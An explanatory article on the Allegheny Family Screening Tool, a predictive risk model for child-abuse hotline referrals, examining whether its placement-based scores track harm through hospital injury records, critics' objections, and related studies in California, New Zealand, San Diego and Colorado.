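# Hospital Injury Records as a Test of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

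## What the Allegheny score predicts and why that was disputed

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is a statistical model that scores reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff at the county's child-abuse hotline have used it since August 2016 to help decide which reports to investigate. It is a predictive risk model, meaning that it uses records public agencies already keep to estimate the chance of a future event, in this case placement, the removal of a child from home into foster or other out-of-home care. Critics and developers have argued for years over whether placement is a fair guide to harm. In 2020 Rhema Vaithianathan, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and three colleagues, some of whom had built the tool, published a paper in *JAMA Pediatrics* comparing its scores with hospital injury records.

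### From a hotline call to a score

A referral is a report to the hotline alleging that someone has abused or neglected a child. Pennsylvania law sorts referrals into two classes. The county must start an investigation within 24 hours if the allegation is of abuse or severe neglect. These made up 17% of reports in 2015. The law calls the rest general protective services, and the tool is meant for these referrals, which the county can choose whether to investigate. A call screener collects details from the caller, looks up the people named, rates the risk and safety concerns, and runs the tool. The screener and a supervisor then either screen the referral in, which opens an investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. Sometimes a worker visits the family before they decide. Between April 2010 and May 2016, staff screened out 52% of 116,436 general protective services referrals,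 according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of the tool's technical reports and evaluations.

Screeners could already search the county's data warehouse, which links records from many public programs. But they lacked the time to read it all and had no common way of weighing it, so a father's recent trouble with the law might count heavily in one referral and go unnoticed in another. An older county web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, reports that an analysis of the old practice found staff had screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. Because "highest-risk" here means "scored highest by the model", these figures measure how much staff and the model disagreed,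 not which of them was right about the children.

Version 1 of the tool ran from August 2016 to November 2018. It used child-welfare files, jail bookings, juvenile probation, public benefits, mental-health and addiction treatment, and ZIP-code poverty data. The developers built more than 800 variables from these sources to describe the child and everyone else on the referral, such as whether a person had ever been in the county jail and for how many days, and kept 112 of them. Version 2 followed in December 2018. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explained in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that they had added birth records and the allegation itself, and had removed public benefits and most of the mental-health and addiction fields, because the live data no longer matched their training data.

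The model calculates each child's probability of placement within two years and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers about 5% of child-referrals (one child on one referral), so a 20 means the child ranks in the top 5% for predicted risk, not that placement is likely. Under Version 1, the highest-risk band contained 24% of referrals. Of these, 22% ended in placement within two years, compared with 2% in the lowest band.

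Screeners see one score per referral, the highest of any child on it, so referrals tend to score higher than individual children. About 15% of child-referrals score 18 to 20, but 24% of referrals met the criteria for the high-risk protocol introduced with Version 2. Under that protocol, staff investigate any referral that scores above 17 and includes a child aged 16 or under, unless a supervisor overrides the default in writing. A corresponding low-risk protocol recommends screening out the referrals it covers.

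Staff do use their discretion. From December 2016 to November 2018, they screened in only 61% of the referrals that Version 1 had marked as "mandatory" and screened in 31% of those in the lowest band. Investigators and later caseworkers never see the score, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explained in a review of research on the tool, and the courts have no access to it. So a high score cannot directly influence the people who decide on a placement, but it can still affect placement indirectly by making an investigation more likely.

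### Why the model needed a stand-in

A model of this kind learns from past cases in which the outcome, or label, was recorded. The outcome that matters for a hotline is harm to the child, but most of that harm is never recorded because much abuse goes unreported. The developers therefore had to use a proxy label, a recorded outcome that the model learns to predict in place of the harm itself.

In an April 2017 methodology report, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services later included in its collection, Vaithianathan and four co-authors considered which outcome the model should predict. Investigators' findings that maltreatment had occurred had no very meaningful definition for general protective services referrals. Deaths and near-deaths are objective, but there were too few to train a model with hundreds of candidate variables reliably. The researchers found only 21 children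 who died or nearly died of maltreatment more than 50 days after a referral, a gap they required in order to exclude incidents that had prompted the referral. Staff had screened out ten of the 21.

The difference between what the authors called latent and observed risk is harder to describe than the problem of rarity. Latent risk is the chance that a child will come to harm if the county does nothing. To estimate it directly, researchers would need to follow referred children whom the agency had left entirely alone and see who came to harm within two years. Researchers who predict hospital readmission can get something close to this by studying patients who received no services after discharge. No such data exist in child protection, because the county investigates about half of the children and then offers services to some families and removes children from others. If an investigation leads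 to help and the help works, a child at high latent risk has a clean record.

Write $x$ for everything the county's records hold about a child at the time of the call. The quantity of interest is

$$P(\text{harm within two years} \mid x, \text{no action by the county}),$$

and the quantity that the placement model estimates is

$$P(\text{placement within two years} \mid x, \text{screened in}).$$

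The two probabilities differ in both outcome and condition. The model predicts placement instead of harm, and only for children whom the county chose to investigate. Its developers deliberately conditioned on the screening decision because the model might otherwise have learned to reproduce the past choices of hotline staff. Within two years, 13% of screened-in children were placed, against 5% of screened-out children. Those two figures can't show whether staff had picked out the children in more danger or whether investigation itself leads to removal. But conditioning holds only the screening decision fixed, so the label still reflects later decisions by investigators, caseworkers and judges. Version 2 was also trained on only the 45,801 child-referrals, out of 82,211, that staff had screened in, while hotline workers apply it to new referrals before anyone has made that decision.

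Version 1 predicted two outcomes, one for each of the screener's options. For children whom staff had screened out, one model predicted re-referral, meaning another report within two years. The reasoning was that a family unlikely to be reported again could be spared an investigation. For children whom staff had screened in, the other model predicted placement within two years, because removal was considered the most drastic step the system takes and a sign of the most concentrated risk and need. The screener saw the higher of the two scores.

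Version 2 predicted only placement, and later versions have done the same. Vaithianathan and colleagues gave several reasons for dropping re-referral. A high re-referral score could reflect a custody dispute in which people kept calling about the same issue. Initial reports are the most racially disproportionate step, so a model of future reports gave too much weight to Black children. Call screeners found high re-referral scores less convincing as grounds for investigation, and a check against hospital records suggested that the re-referral model added nothing to the placement model.

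The usual measure of how well the model predicts placement is the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later placed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. Random scores would give 50%. Version 2 reached 76%. The developers first reported about the same for Version 1, then found that they had split siblings between the training and test data, which inflated the result. The county's corrected figure is 70%. Placement is only a proxy for harm, though, and if it tracks harm badly, a model that predicts placement more accurately will still predict harm badly.

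### Eubanks's objection and the county's answers

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany, examined the tool in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. That November, she objected to its label in Scientific American's *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse*. She wrote that the developers had used placement to stand in for harm because deaths and near-deaths were too few. The model therefore predicts a decision by the agency and the legal system to remove a child, "not the actual occurrence of maltreatment". She accepted that the developers had done this out of necessity and without ill intent, but concluded that child well-being is too subjective to be a good subject for prediction.

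In the article, she also made two arguments about who gets into the data. The county's warehouse holds records on people who use public services, but not on a richer family that hires a nanny or pays privately for addiction treatment. As a result, she wrote, the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting". Citing the county's own research, she also argued that most of the racial disproportion comes from reports by members of the community, who report African-American families three times as often as white families, and biracial families four times as often. Screeners had treated the groups almost alike, screening in 69% of cases with African-American or biracial children and 65% of cases with white children.

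Eubanks named only placement as the proxy, but her point about callers counts more directly against the re-referral label, which Version 1 still used when the article came out. A repeat report records what callers did, while placement comes at least several decisions later.

She and the county had already clashed that winter. *Wired* ran an excerpt from the book on January 15, 2018, and on January 31 the county published a statement charging her with "numerous inaccuracies". Eubanks (2018) replied on February 16. To the complaint that she had wrongly described the tool as targeting poor families, she answered with a remark that Erin Dalton, then head of the county's data analysis office, had made to her in an interview: "We definitely oversample the poor." The county had also denied that a high enough score automatically triggers an investigation. Eubanks held that a process is automatic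 if it goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. She asked as well for the weights of the variables, which she said the county and its contractors had refused to give her. (The methodology report offers them on request.)

Eubanks's answer did not return to the label, but one of its arguments depends on it. The county had acknowledged that about 30% of the cases in the highest-risk class did not lead to an investigation. Eubanks took this to mean that staff had dismissed the cases as baseless, which she saw as a sign of an unacceptably high error rate. But an override shows only that a supervisor disagreed with the score, not that the score was wrong. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services later explained that many of the children in such cases are older, with long histories in the system and a current allegation that does not seem like abuse or neglect to the screeners. The supervisor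 may have been right to close the case or may have missed a child in danger, and the number of overrides does not show which.

In a list of frequently asked questions dated April 2019, the county addressed whether the tool "just" predicts the decisions of the child-welfare system. It answered that it is hard to find outcomes that are both independent of the system and common enough to predict. It called placement "reasonably independent" of the agency because a judge orders it after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. It considered re-referral independent because the calls come from the community. Alex Jutca, who leads the department's analytics, made the same case for placement in the Statecraft interview *How to Fix Risk Assessment in Child Welfare*, though he acknowledged that a judge's decision may be biased.

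This is only a partial answer. A hearing with lawyers on every side probably does weed out some unjustified removals, but the judge rules only on families the agency has already investigated, and harm that nobody reported never comes to court. An outcome can also be independent of the agency and still be a poor measure of harm. Re-referral calls came from outside the agency, yet the developers dropped re-referral as a label because it was too loosely tied to serious abuse and neglect. The county's own language has been inconsistent. In 2017 the developers described placement as a sign that child protection workers were worried enough to remove the child, which is close to Eubanks's description. The older web page spoke of the chance of "future out-of-home placement". The current page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as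 an estimate of the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", without mentioning that placement is the proxy for harm.

In their account of Version 2, the tool's developers, Vaithianathan and colleagues, wrote that there were "valid concerns" that a model trained on placement might be predicting how the system would respond to a child rather than the child's underlying risk. They thought resolving this required an outcome that the child-welfare system had not produced, rather than better reasoning about judges and callers. The test was whether, among children reported to the hotline, higher scores were associated with harm recorded by someone other than the agency.

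## The hospital study and its results

In 2017, the tool's developers looked in the records of Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh for a sign of harm that did not depend on decisions by the county's caseworkers or the courts. Hospital injuries fit because the emergency doctors who record how a child was hurt do not decide whether to remove the child from home.

### The 2017 analysis

The developers wrote a few pages on hospital visits in the April 2017 methodology report, which is in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services collection. They wrote them with two doctors at the hospital, Srinivasan Suresh and Rachel Berger, who later co-wrote the 2020 paper. A third party linked the county's general protective services referrals to the hospital's records by name, date of birth and Social Security number. The developers counted emergency department visits and inpatient admissions from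 February 2002 to the end of 2015. Of the 64,371 children named in referrals between April 2010 and May 2016, 16,371 had at least one such visit or admission. The report lists this share as 25.23%, but the counts work out to 25.4%.

Vaithianathan and colleagues later called the hospital an ideal source because most children in the county use it, whereas means-tested records cover only families poor enough to qualify for a program. Using hospital records partly addresses Eubanks's complaint about who gets into the data, but only for the outcome, not for the variables used to calculate the score. However, a quarter of children over almost fourteen years is a low share for a hospital that most local children use, though some of the others presumably never needed it. The developers acknowledged that they could not link every child, and Vaithianathan told the NZ Herald in 2020 that children drop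 in and out of county databases as families move across county lines. If the rates are calculated over all referred children, as the report's wording suggests, a child whose records failed to link counts as uninjured. The developers also discarded 33,081 hospital records, 18.83% of the total, that had no diagnosis code or admission time.

The researchers sorted the remaining injuries using the external-cause codes of ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which record how an injury happened. Most of their sixteen categories are for accidents, such as falls (E880 to E888), transport injuries, poisoning, fire and drowning. The categories closest to maltreatment are physical assault (E960 to E978) and accidents due to abandonment or neglect (E904). Self-inflicted injuries (E950 to E959) and injuries that may have been either accidental or deliberate (E980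 to E989) have separate categories. An assault code means that another person caused the injury, but that person need not be a parent. The assault range includes both a toddler beaten at home and a teenager hurt in a street fight, and its codes from E970 onward are for injuries from police action.

The developers then compared children with a placement score of 20 to children with a score of 1. Among children aged 7 to 17, 0.65% of those scoring 20 had an encounter for self-inflicted injury, against 0.03% of those scoring 1, a ratio of about 21. For physical assault, the rates were 3.14% and 0.18%, a ratio of 17. For accidental falls, they were 5.25% and 3.79%, a ratio of 1.4.

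The weak result for falls is evidence against the possibility that high-scoring children were just more likely to visit this hospital, or easier to link to its records. If that were the explanation, falls should rise with the score about as steeply as assaults do, and they don't. Age may explain part of the contrast, since small children fall more and teenagers fight more, and the report describes no adjustment for age. The large ratios also start from very low rates, so the 21-fold difference in self-inflicted injury amounts to about six more children in every 1,000.

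The Allegheny County Department of Human Services repeated that figure in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), writing that a child who scores 20 at referral is 21 times more likely than a child who scores 1 to be "hospitalized for a self-inflicted injury". This overstates the result, because the count includes emergency visits after which the child went home. The words "at referral" also wrongly imply that the score always came before the injury. The developers used each child's highest score and counted injuries whenever they had happened, so a child treated in 2005 and scored 20 in 2014 would count as a high-scoring injured child. Children with more referrals also had more chances to score 20. The 2017 rates therefore show that high scores and injuries tend to occur in the same children, but not that the scores predicted the injuries.

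A less prominent analysis in the same pages considered whether referrals came before or after the hospital encounter. The developers selected children who had both an encounter and a referral within two years of it, and averaged their highest placement scores separately for referrals before and after the encounter. They left out referrals in the 30 days after an encounter, since the hospital visit might have prompted them. Before the encounter, the average score was 12.0 for falls, 14.5 for self-inflicted injuries, 15.0 for assaults and 17.2 for abandonment or neglect, though the last figure is based on 13 cases. So children who later came to the hospital with assault injuries already had higher scores, on average, than those who later came with falls. This is better evidence of prediction than the 21-fold ratio, but the analysis included only children who reached the hospital, so it cannot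 show how often children with a given score were injured.

The average scores after the hospital encounter were 12.0 for falls and 15.1 for assaults, almost the same as before it. The average for self-inflicted injury was 17.0, about two and a half points higher than before. The before and after groups cover different years and partly different children, so the gap may not be a real rise. But Version 1 used mental-health treatment records, and a child who self-harms may well enter treatment afterwards. If so, the self-harm led to some of the high scores recorded after it.

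### The design of the 2020 study

In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues tested whether a score built to predict placement also predicts hospital encounters for injury. They conducted a retrospective cohort study, in which researchers assemble a group of people from past records and compare what happened to them. The full *JAMA Pediatrics* article is not openly available, so this account relies on its abstract, the county's technical reports and a statement from Auckland University of Technology (AUT), where two of the authors worked.

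The study covered 47,305 children reported to the county between April 1, 2010 and May 4, 2016. Their average age at referral was 8, about half were girls, and 59.6% were Black. The researchers again used records from Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. This time they described the linkage as probabilistic, meaning they treated two records as the same child's when the identifying details agreed closely enough. This method misses some real injuries and assigns some children injuries that belong to others. If these errors are equally common at every score, they usually make the groups look more alike than they are, but they exaggerate the difference if the county has fuller details on high-scoring children and their records are therefore linked more often.

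The outcomes were encounters between 2002 and 2015 for injuries of any cause, for abuse injuries, and for suicide or self-inflicted harm. The researchers compared the 5% of children at highest predicted risk with the 50% at lowest risk. In 2017 the low group was children with a score of 1. The new low group roughly matches scores of 1 to 10, which makes the contrast with the top group less extreme, but it is far larger, so chance affects its rates less.

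Cancer served as the placebo outcome, which the score should not predict. The risk factors behind a high score, such as a parent's time in jail, could not plausibly cause cancer in a child. An association between the score and cancer would therefore suggest that something in the records, such as better linkage for high-scoring children, was creating a spurious relationship between high scores and hospital visits. Cancer is a weaker check on differences in how readily families seek care, because almost every child with cancer ends up in a hospital, while parents differ in whether they take a child with a sprained wrist to an emergency department.

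### The rates and their units

Children in the top group had more encounters of all three kinds. The table gives the percentage of children with an encounter, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals show how far chance alone could plausibly have shifted each percentage.

| Encounter | Highest 5% of scores | Lowest 50% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Injury of any cause | 14.5 (13.1 to 15.9) | 4.9 (4.7 to 5.2) |
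| Abuse injury | 2.0 (1.5 to 2.6) | 0.2 (0.2 to 0.3) |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.4) | 0.1 (0.1 to 0.1) |

The rate for injuries of any cause is about three times as high in the top group. AUT's *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk* (2020) puts the ratio at nine for abuse injuries and ten for suicide or self-harm. As in 2017, the gap is widest for the injuries most closely tied to violence and distress. None of the intervals for the two groups overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. The county had already published the 2017 analysis, with three of the same authors, when AUT announced in 2020 that there had been no earlier evidence that children flagged by the tool were at higher risk of hospital admission.

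The researchers found no association between risk scores and cancer encounters. This finding is hard to interpret because the abstract reports no cancer rates. Childhood cancer is rare, and a group of a few thousand children will contain few cases, so the rates could have been almost equal or there could have been too few cases to tell. *Better Together* (2025), a later field experiment on an algorithmic tool in child protection, followed this study in using cancer as a placebo outcome. It also found no significant effect, and its authors warned that they had too few cases for a strong test.

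The rates have been published with two different units. One version of the abstract gives them per 100 children, as in the table. The copy on Microsoft's website gives the same numbers per 1,000, as does Contemporary Pediatrics' news report *Using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate* (2020). About one in seven of the highest-scoring children had an injury encounter if the rates are per 100, but only about one in seventy if they are per 1,000.

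The confidence intervals settle the matter, because the width of an interval depends on the rate and on the number of children. The calculation that follows is a check on the published figures, not one that the researchers published. For a proportion $p$ among $n$ children, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Five percent of 47,305 is about 2,365 children. If 14.5% of them had an injury encounter, then $p = 0.145$, and the formula gives 14.5% plus or minus 1.4 points, or 13.1% to 15.9%. That is exactly the published interval. If the rate were 14.5 per 1,000, then $p = 0.0145$, and the interval would run from 9.7 to 19.3 per 1,000, more than three times as wide as the published one. The same calculation works for the other two outcomes in the top group:

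| Encounter, highest 5% | Published interval | Expected if per 100 | Expected if per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury of any cause | 13.1 to 15.9 | 13.1 to 15.9 | 9.7 to 19.3 |
| Abuse injury | 1.5 to 2.6 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 0.2 to 3.8 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 | below 0 to 2.3 |

Rounding in the published rate explains the single mismatch of 0.1 in the middle column. The correct unit is per 100 children rather than per 1,000. An interval of 13.1 to 15.9 per 1,000 would have required about 28,000 children in the top group, more than half of the cohort. The 2017 results also support per 100, since 3.14% of children with a score of 20 had an encounter for physical assault, which is much closer to 2.0 per 100 for abuse injuries than to 2.0 per 1,000.

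### How many children the rates describe

Ratios such as nine and ten don't show how much the two groups differ in size. The bottom half of the cohort contains about 23,650 children, ten times as many as the top group. Applying the rounded rates to these sizes gives about 47 children with an abuse-injury encounter in the top group (2.0% of 2,365) and about 47 in the bottom half (0.2% of 23,650). These counts are again calculated from the abstract, not published results. The bottom-half count is less certain because a rate that rounds to 0.2% could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25%, or 35 to 59 children. AUT's ratio of nine suggests slightly more than 50.

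The bottom half of scores included about as many children with abuse injuries as the top group. The score could still be informative. If the county had investigated only the top group, it would have reached about 47 of these children with 2,365 investigations, while reaching a similar number in the bottom half would have taken ten times as many. For suicide and self-harm, the estimate is about 24 children in each group. For injuries of any cause, it is about 1,160 children in the bottom half and about 340 in the top group.

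The same figures imply that about 98% of the top group, some 2,320 children, had no abuse-injury encounter on record. These children were not necessarily false alarms, because neglect often leaves no injury for a hospital to code, and some injured children never reach a hospital or go to another one. But this outcome captures little of what the score predicts. When Vaithianathan and colleagues tested Version 2, about 55% of the referrals in which a child scored 20 ended in placement within two years. The samples differ, but the gap between 55% and 2% is too large for that to matter much. Most of the placements that the model predicts correctly must involve children with no abuse injury in the hospital's records.

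The abstract has no rates for the 45% of children between the two groups, about 21,290 children. If 0.5% of them had an abuse-injury encounter, an arbitrary rate between the two published ones, that would be about 106 children, more than in the top and bottom groups combined. The county's high-risk protocol begins at a score of 18, but the top 5% corresponds to a score of 20 alone. Children who score 18 or 19 fall in the unreported middle, so the published rates do not show whether their risk of injury is closer to that of the top group or the bottom one.

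It is also unclear whether the injuries came before or after the referrals. The researchers described the encounters as occurring "during the follow-up period", which would normally mean after the referral, but the hospital data begin eight years before the earliest referral in the study and end four months before the latest. The researchers do not explain in the abstract how they handled injuries that came before a referral, or which score they used for a child with several. The county tried four methods of choosing the score in its 2019 reanalysis of the linked records. The rates are also not annual. The hospital data allow more than five years of follow-up for a child referred in 2010 and none for a child first referred in 2016.

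The abstract does not explain why the cohort has 47,305 children when the 2017 analysis began with 64,371 from the same range of referral dates. Black children make up 59.6% of the cohort but 44% of the 82,211 child-referrals in the developers' data for Version 2, which cover April 2010 to July 2014. The first figure is a share of children and the second is a share of referrals, but that alone does not obviously explain such a large difference. The abstract also does not define an abuse injury. The county's list of ICD-9 categories has entries for assault and neglect but none for abuse, so an outside researcher could not reconstruct the outcome from it.

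The abstract has no separate results by race either, though the researchers had them. AUT reported that the tool was "particularly sensitive to the risk facing white children". Vaithianathan told the NZ Herald that white children flagged as high risk were 13 times as likely as low-risk white children to have a hospital encounter for an abuse injury, and 15 times as likely to have one for suicide or self-harm. Both ratios are higher than those for the whole cohort. Neither the university's statement nor the newspaper article includes the matching ratios for Black children, who were the majority of those studied.

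## The case that the study vindicated placement as a stand-in for harm

When AUT announced the hospital results in August 2020, Vaithianathan said that models trained to predict removal "can find children at real risk of harm". In her view, this settled a long debate over using removal as a proxy for harm. She also concluded that more child-protection work with children at high risk of placement might reduce harm, and that agencies might be under-protecting white children, whose risk the score picked up especially well. In the abstract, she and her co-authors concluded only that reported children at high risk of placement are also at higher risk of hospital encounters for injury, which does not by itself settle the debate.

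### The argument from an outside record

Suppose that the score measures only how the agency tends to treat a family, such as how closely it watches them and how readily its workers go to court. Suppose also that these habits have nothing to do with how often a reported child gets hurt. Then, among referred children, knowing the score should not change the estimated chance of an injury:

$$P(\text{injury} \mid \text{score}, \text{referred}) = P(\text{injury} \mid \text{referred}).$$

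The hospital data contradict this, because injuries were far more common in the top group than in the bottom half. At least one of the two assumptions must therefore be false. Those who think the study vindicated placement reject the first. They infer that the judges and caseworkers who decided past placements were responding, at least in part, to real danger, and that the model learned to detect it.

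Assault and self-harm rose steeply with the score, while accidental falls barely rose and cancer showed no association. Heavier hospital use or easier record linkage would not explain this difference. Assault is an obvious result of abuse. Self-harm is a less direct sign, but earlier research has linked it to parental neglect and sexual abuse.

Nobody could have acted on the scores, because the hospital records end before hotline staff began using the tool. The researchers must have calculated the scores afterwards from old files, so a score of 20 could not have led a doctor to look harder for abuse.

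The county's interventions may have reduced the measured association between scores and injuries. The county removed many high-scoring children from home and offered services to other families. If these steps prevented injuries, the gap between the groups would have been wider without them. This problem of latent risk made harm hard to use as a label, but here it supports the developers' case.

This is strong evidence against the extreme view that the score reflects only agency behavior. The score could still reflect both danger and agency habits.

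### Injury studies in other places

Putnam-Hornstein had been checking child-protection records against deaths and injuries for almost a decade. In *Report of Maltreatment as a Risk Factor for Injury Death* (2011), she linked birth, child-protection and death records for more than 4.3 million children born in California between 1999 and 2006. She compared children with an earlier report of nonfatal maltreatment to children with none, adjusting for risk factors recorded at birth. Before age five, the reported children died of intentional injuries at 5.9 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 7.8) and of unintentional injuries at twice the rate (1.7 to 2.4). A previous report was the strongest independent risk factor she found for injury death.

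A link with deaths is harder to explain away than a hotline report, which a skeptic could dismiss as a sign of who gets watched. The ratio was also larger for intentional injuries than for accidents, much as in Pittsburgh. But this study compared reported children with unreported ones, whereas a call screener chooses among children who have all been reported. In *Preventable Injury Deaths*, Putnam-Hornstein (2012) used the same kind of measure to test for racial bias in California's findings of maltreatment. Per excess death, Black children had substantiated maltreatment at rates equal to or lower than those of white children, and she concluded that the racial gap in the records reflected a real difference in risk.

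She also worked on *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment* (2018), which tested a predictive model in New Zealand. The doubt there was much the same as in Allegheny. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarizes medical research, said it was unclear whether the link between family characteristics and substantiated maltreatment "merely reflects surveillance or reporting bias".

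The researchers trained the model on children born in 2010 to predict whether child protective services would substantiate maltreatment by age two. The model used government records available at birth, including the mother's age and the parents' criminal history. The researchers then scored the 60,006 children born in 2011 and followed them to age three. Among the 10% with the highest scores, mortality after the first weeks of life was 4.8 times that of other children, and the risk of hospitalization was twice as high. For the top 20%, the ratios were 4.2 and 1.8.

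Half of the children who died of inflicted or unintentional injuries had been in the top 10% at birth, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics (2018). Half of the children hospitalized for maltreatment-related injury had been too. If a tenth of children account for half the cases, their rate is nine times that of everyone else.

This study avoids a weakness in the Allegheny rates because its scores date from birth and so always came before the injuries. However, its model was trained to predict findings by the agency's own investigators, which are arguably more open than court-ordered placements to the charge that the model predicts the system's behavior rather than harm. The model also ranked every child born in the country, including those in families that no one would ever report. Picking out danger across a whole population is easier than picking it out among families already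 reported to a hotline, which is what the Allegheny study attempted.

A later project in San Diego, by John Prindle and colleagues, also trained a model to predict placement, using only child-protection records. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), a blog post on the research, reported that children in the top 10% of placement risk had hospital encounters for maltreatment at roughly five times the rate of the bottom 50%. Mathematica's *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* reports that the project found no relationship between risk level and medical encounters unrelated to maltreatment. Those encounters are a better test than cancer of whether differences in care-seeking explain the result.

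### Deaths and near-deaths

The developers had too few deaths to train a model, but they could check whether high scores were associated with deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment. The county calls these Act 33 events, after the state law that provides for reviews of them. The 2017 methodology report in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services collection identifies 127 referred children who were involved in such an event at some point. The developers fitted a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to 99,351 child-referrals. A rise of ten percentage points in the predicted chance of placement was associated with a rise of 0.05 percentage points in the chance of a death or near-death, an increase of about half over the average chance of 0.1%.

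The 127 include children whom callers reported only after the event, so their scores came too late to predict it. A fairer test uses the 21 children with a referral more than 50 days beforehand. The developers could calculate placement scores for 18 of these referrals, and nine scored 15 or higher. Scores of 15 to 20 cover 30% of child-referrals, so an uninformative score would have put five or six of the 18 in that range. By a simple binomial calculation, which is not in the county's report, chance alone would produce nine or more about 6% of the time. By itself, the result is weak evidence that the placement score predicts harm.

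The county also used the Act 33 cases to set the threshold for Version 1's "mandatory" class, because its leaders cared most about these cases. That class contained 24% of all referrals but 49% of the Act 33 referrals in the analysis (60 of 123). The lowest class contained 20% of all referrals and only seven of the 123. These figures overstate the tool's performance a little, since the county used the same cases to choose the threshold. The developers said that they used the Act 33 events to identify high-risk families, and did not claim that an investigation would have prevented the events.

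For Version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues counted only deaths and near-deaths that came more than 50 days after the referral. Each additional point on the 20-point scale was associated with 0.074 more such events per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 0.040 to 0.108). If the effect were constant along the scale, a score of 20 would mean about 1.4 more events per 1,000 than a score of 1. The developers also built the model three other ways and got estimates between 0.059 and 0.070. They did not report the number of events, which was probably small, since a similar period had yielded only 21 children in 2017. Even so, the 2019 result is better evidence than the first regression, because none of the events could have prompted the referral that the model scored.

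### Choosing between two labels

Hospital records also helped the developers decide what Version 2 should predict. Version 1 scored placement and re-referral separately, so the developers could compare each score with injury encounters, an outcome that neither model had used. Vaithianathan and colleagues reported that the re-referral scores "did not create value above and beyond the placement model", meaning that they added little to the placement scores in identifying children with injury encounters.

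Supporters of placement value this comparison because either label could have failed the hospital check. Passing would mean little if almost any score built from county records would have passed. But the re-referral model drew on the same data warehouse and many of the same families, and it added nothing.

The developers reported the result in one sentence, without figures, and it was only one of their reasons for dropping re-referral. When the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reviewed the research in 2024, it cited only face validity to explain the change, saying that high re-referral scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. The hospital check, which came before the *JAMA Pediatrics* paper, probably confirmed a choice the developers already had other grounds to make.

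They then compared the Version 2 scores with the same hospital records, using each child's highest score and a randomly selected one. They first counted injuries at any time, then only those after the referral. They reported that the scores correlated positively with injury, abuse injury and suicide encounters. The association therefore does not depend entirely on injuries that came before the score.

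### How others used the study

Child Welfare Monitor called the 2020 result particularly significant because harm, rather than placement, was what the developers had really wanted to predict. The blog described the lack of attention from the media and child-welfare leaders as disappointing. It quoted a March 2023 commentary by Dee Wilson, who considered the tool "a powerful algorithm" for one of the most important safety outcomes in child protection. Wilson based this on the contrast between the top 5% and the bottom 50%, so his judgment adds no new evidence. (The blog also gives the suicide rates per thousand when they should be per hundred.)

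The post also quotes the researchers as finding that the rate of any-cause injury encounters climbed more steeply from a score of 17 upward, which the abstract doesn't mention. If that is right, the high-risk protocol, which starts at 18, covers roughly the range of scores where the risk of injury rises fastest, and not just children who score 20.

The county's own 2024 research summary does not cite the paper, perhaps because the summary concentrates on causal research and the hospital study measured only an association. For hospital evidence, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services used a 2022 draft report on a randomized trial in Larimer County, Colorado.

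### The Colorado field experiment

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, the economists who ran that trial, posted a paper on it in February 2025 and revised it a year later as *Better Together*. They cited the 2020 study to support using injury and self-harm as signs of maltreatment, and so treated the link between hospital injuries and maltreatment as well enough established to judge an algorithm by.

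Vaithianathan and colleagues also built the Colorado tool. Like the Allegheny tool, it predicts removal within two years, but it relies mainly on families' past contact with child protection and does not use the current allegation. In Larimer County, teams of about five workers meet each weekday to decide which referrals to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned households to have their scores either shown to the team or withheld. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals.

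Grimon and Mills obtained records from hospitals across Colorado, which the tool's developers had not had. They combined six kinds of visit into a harm index, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much children differ from one another. Before looking at the tool's effect, they compared its scores with this index in the control group, where no team saw a score, and found that average harm rose with the score. This repeats the central Allegheny finding with a different tool, in another state, and with records that still include a child who moves to another county.

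Children removed to foster care during the trial also had a harm index 0.46 standard deviations higher than children who stayed at home, so placement itself was associated with hospital harm. When teams could not see the scores, the children with a score of 20 whom they screened out had an average harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. This result is about as close as any of these studies comes to measuring latent risk, the harm that follows when the agency does not act, though it is not a pure measure because some of these families received voluntary services or an investigation after a later referral.

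Children whose teams could see the score later scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on the index of hospital harm (p = 0.046). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. The table gives the six components as average visits per child, counted from 30 days after assignment.

| Type of hospital visit | Average without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
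|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

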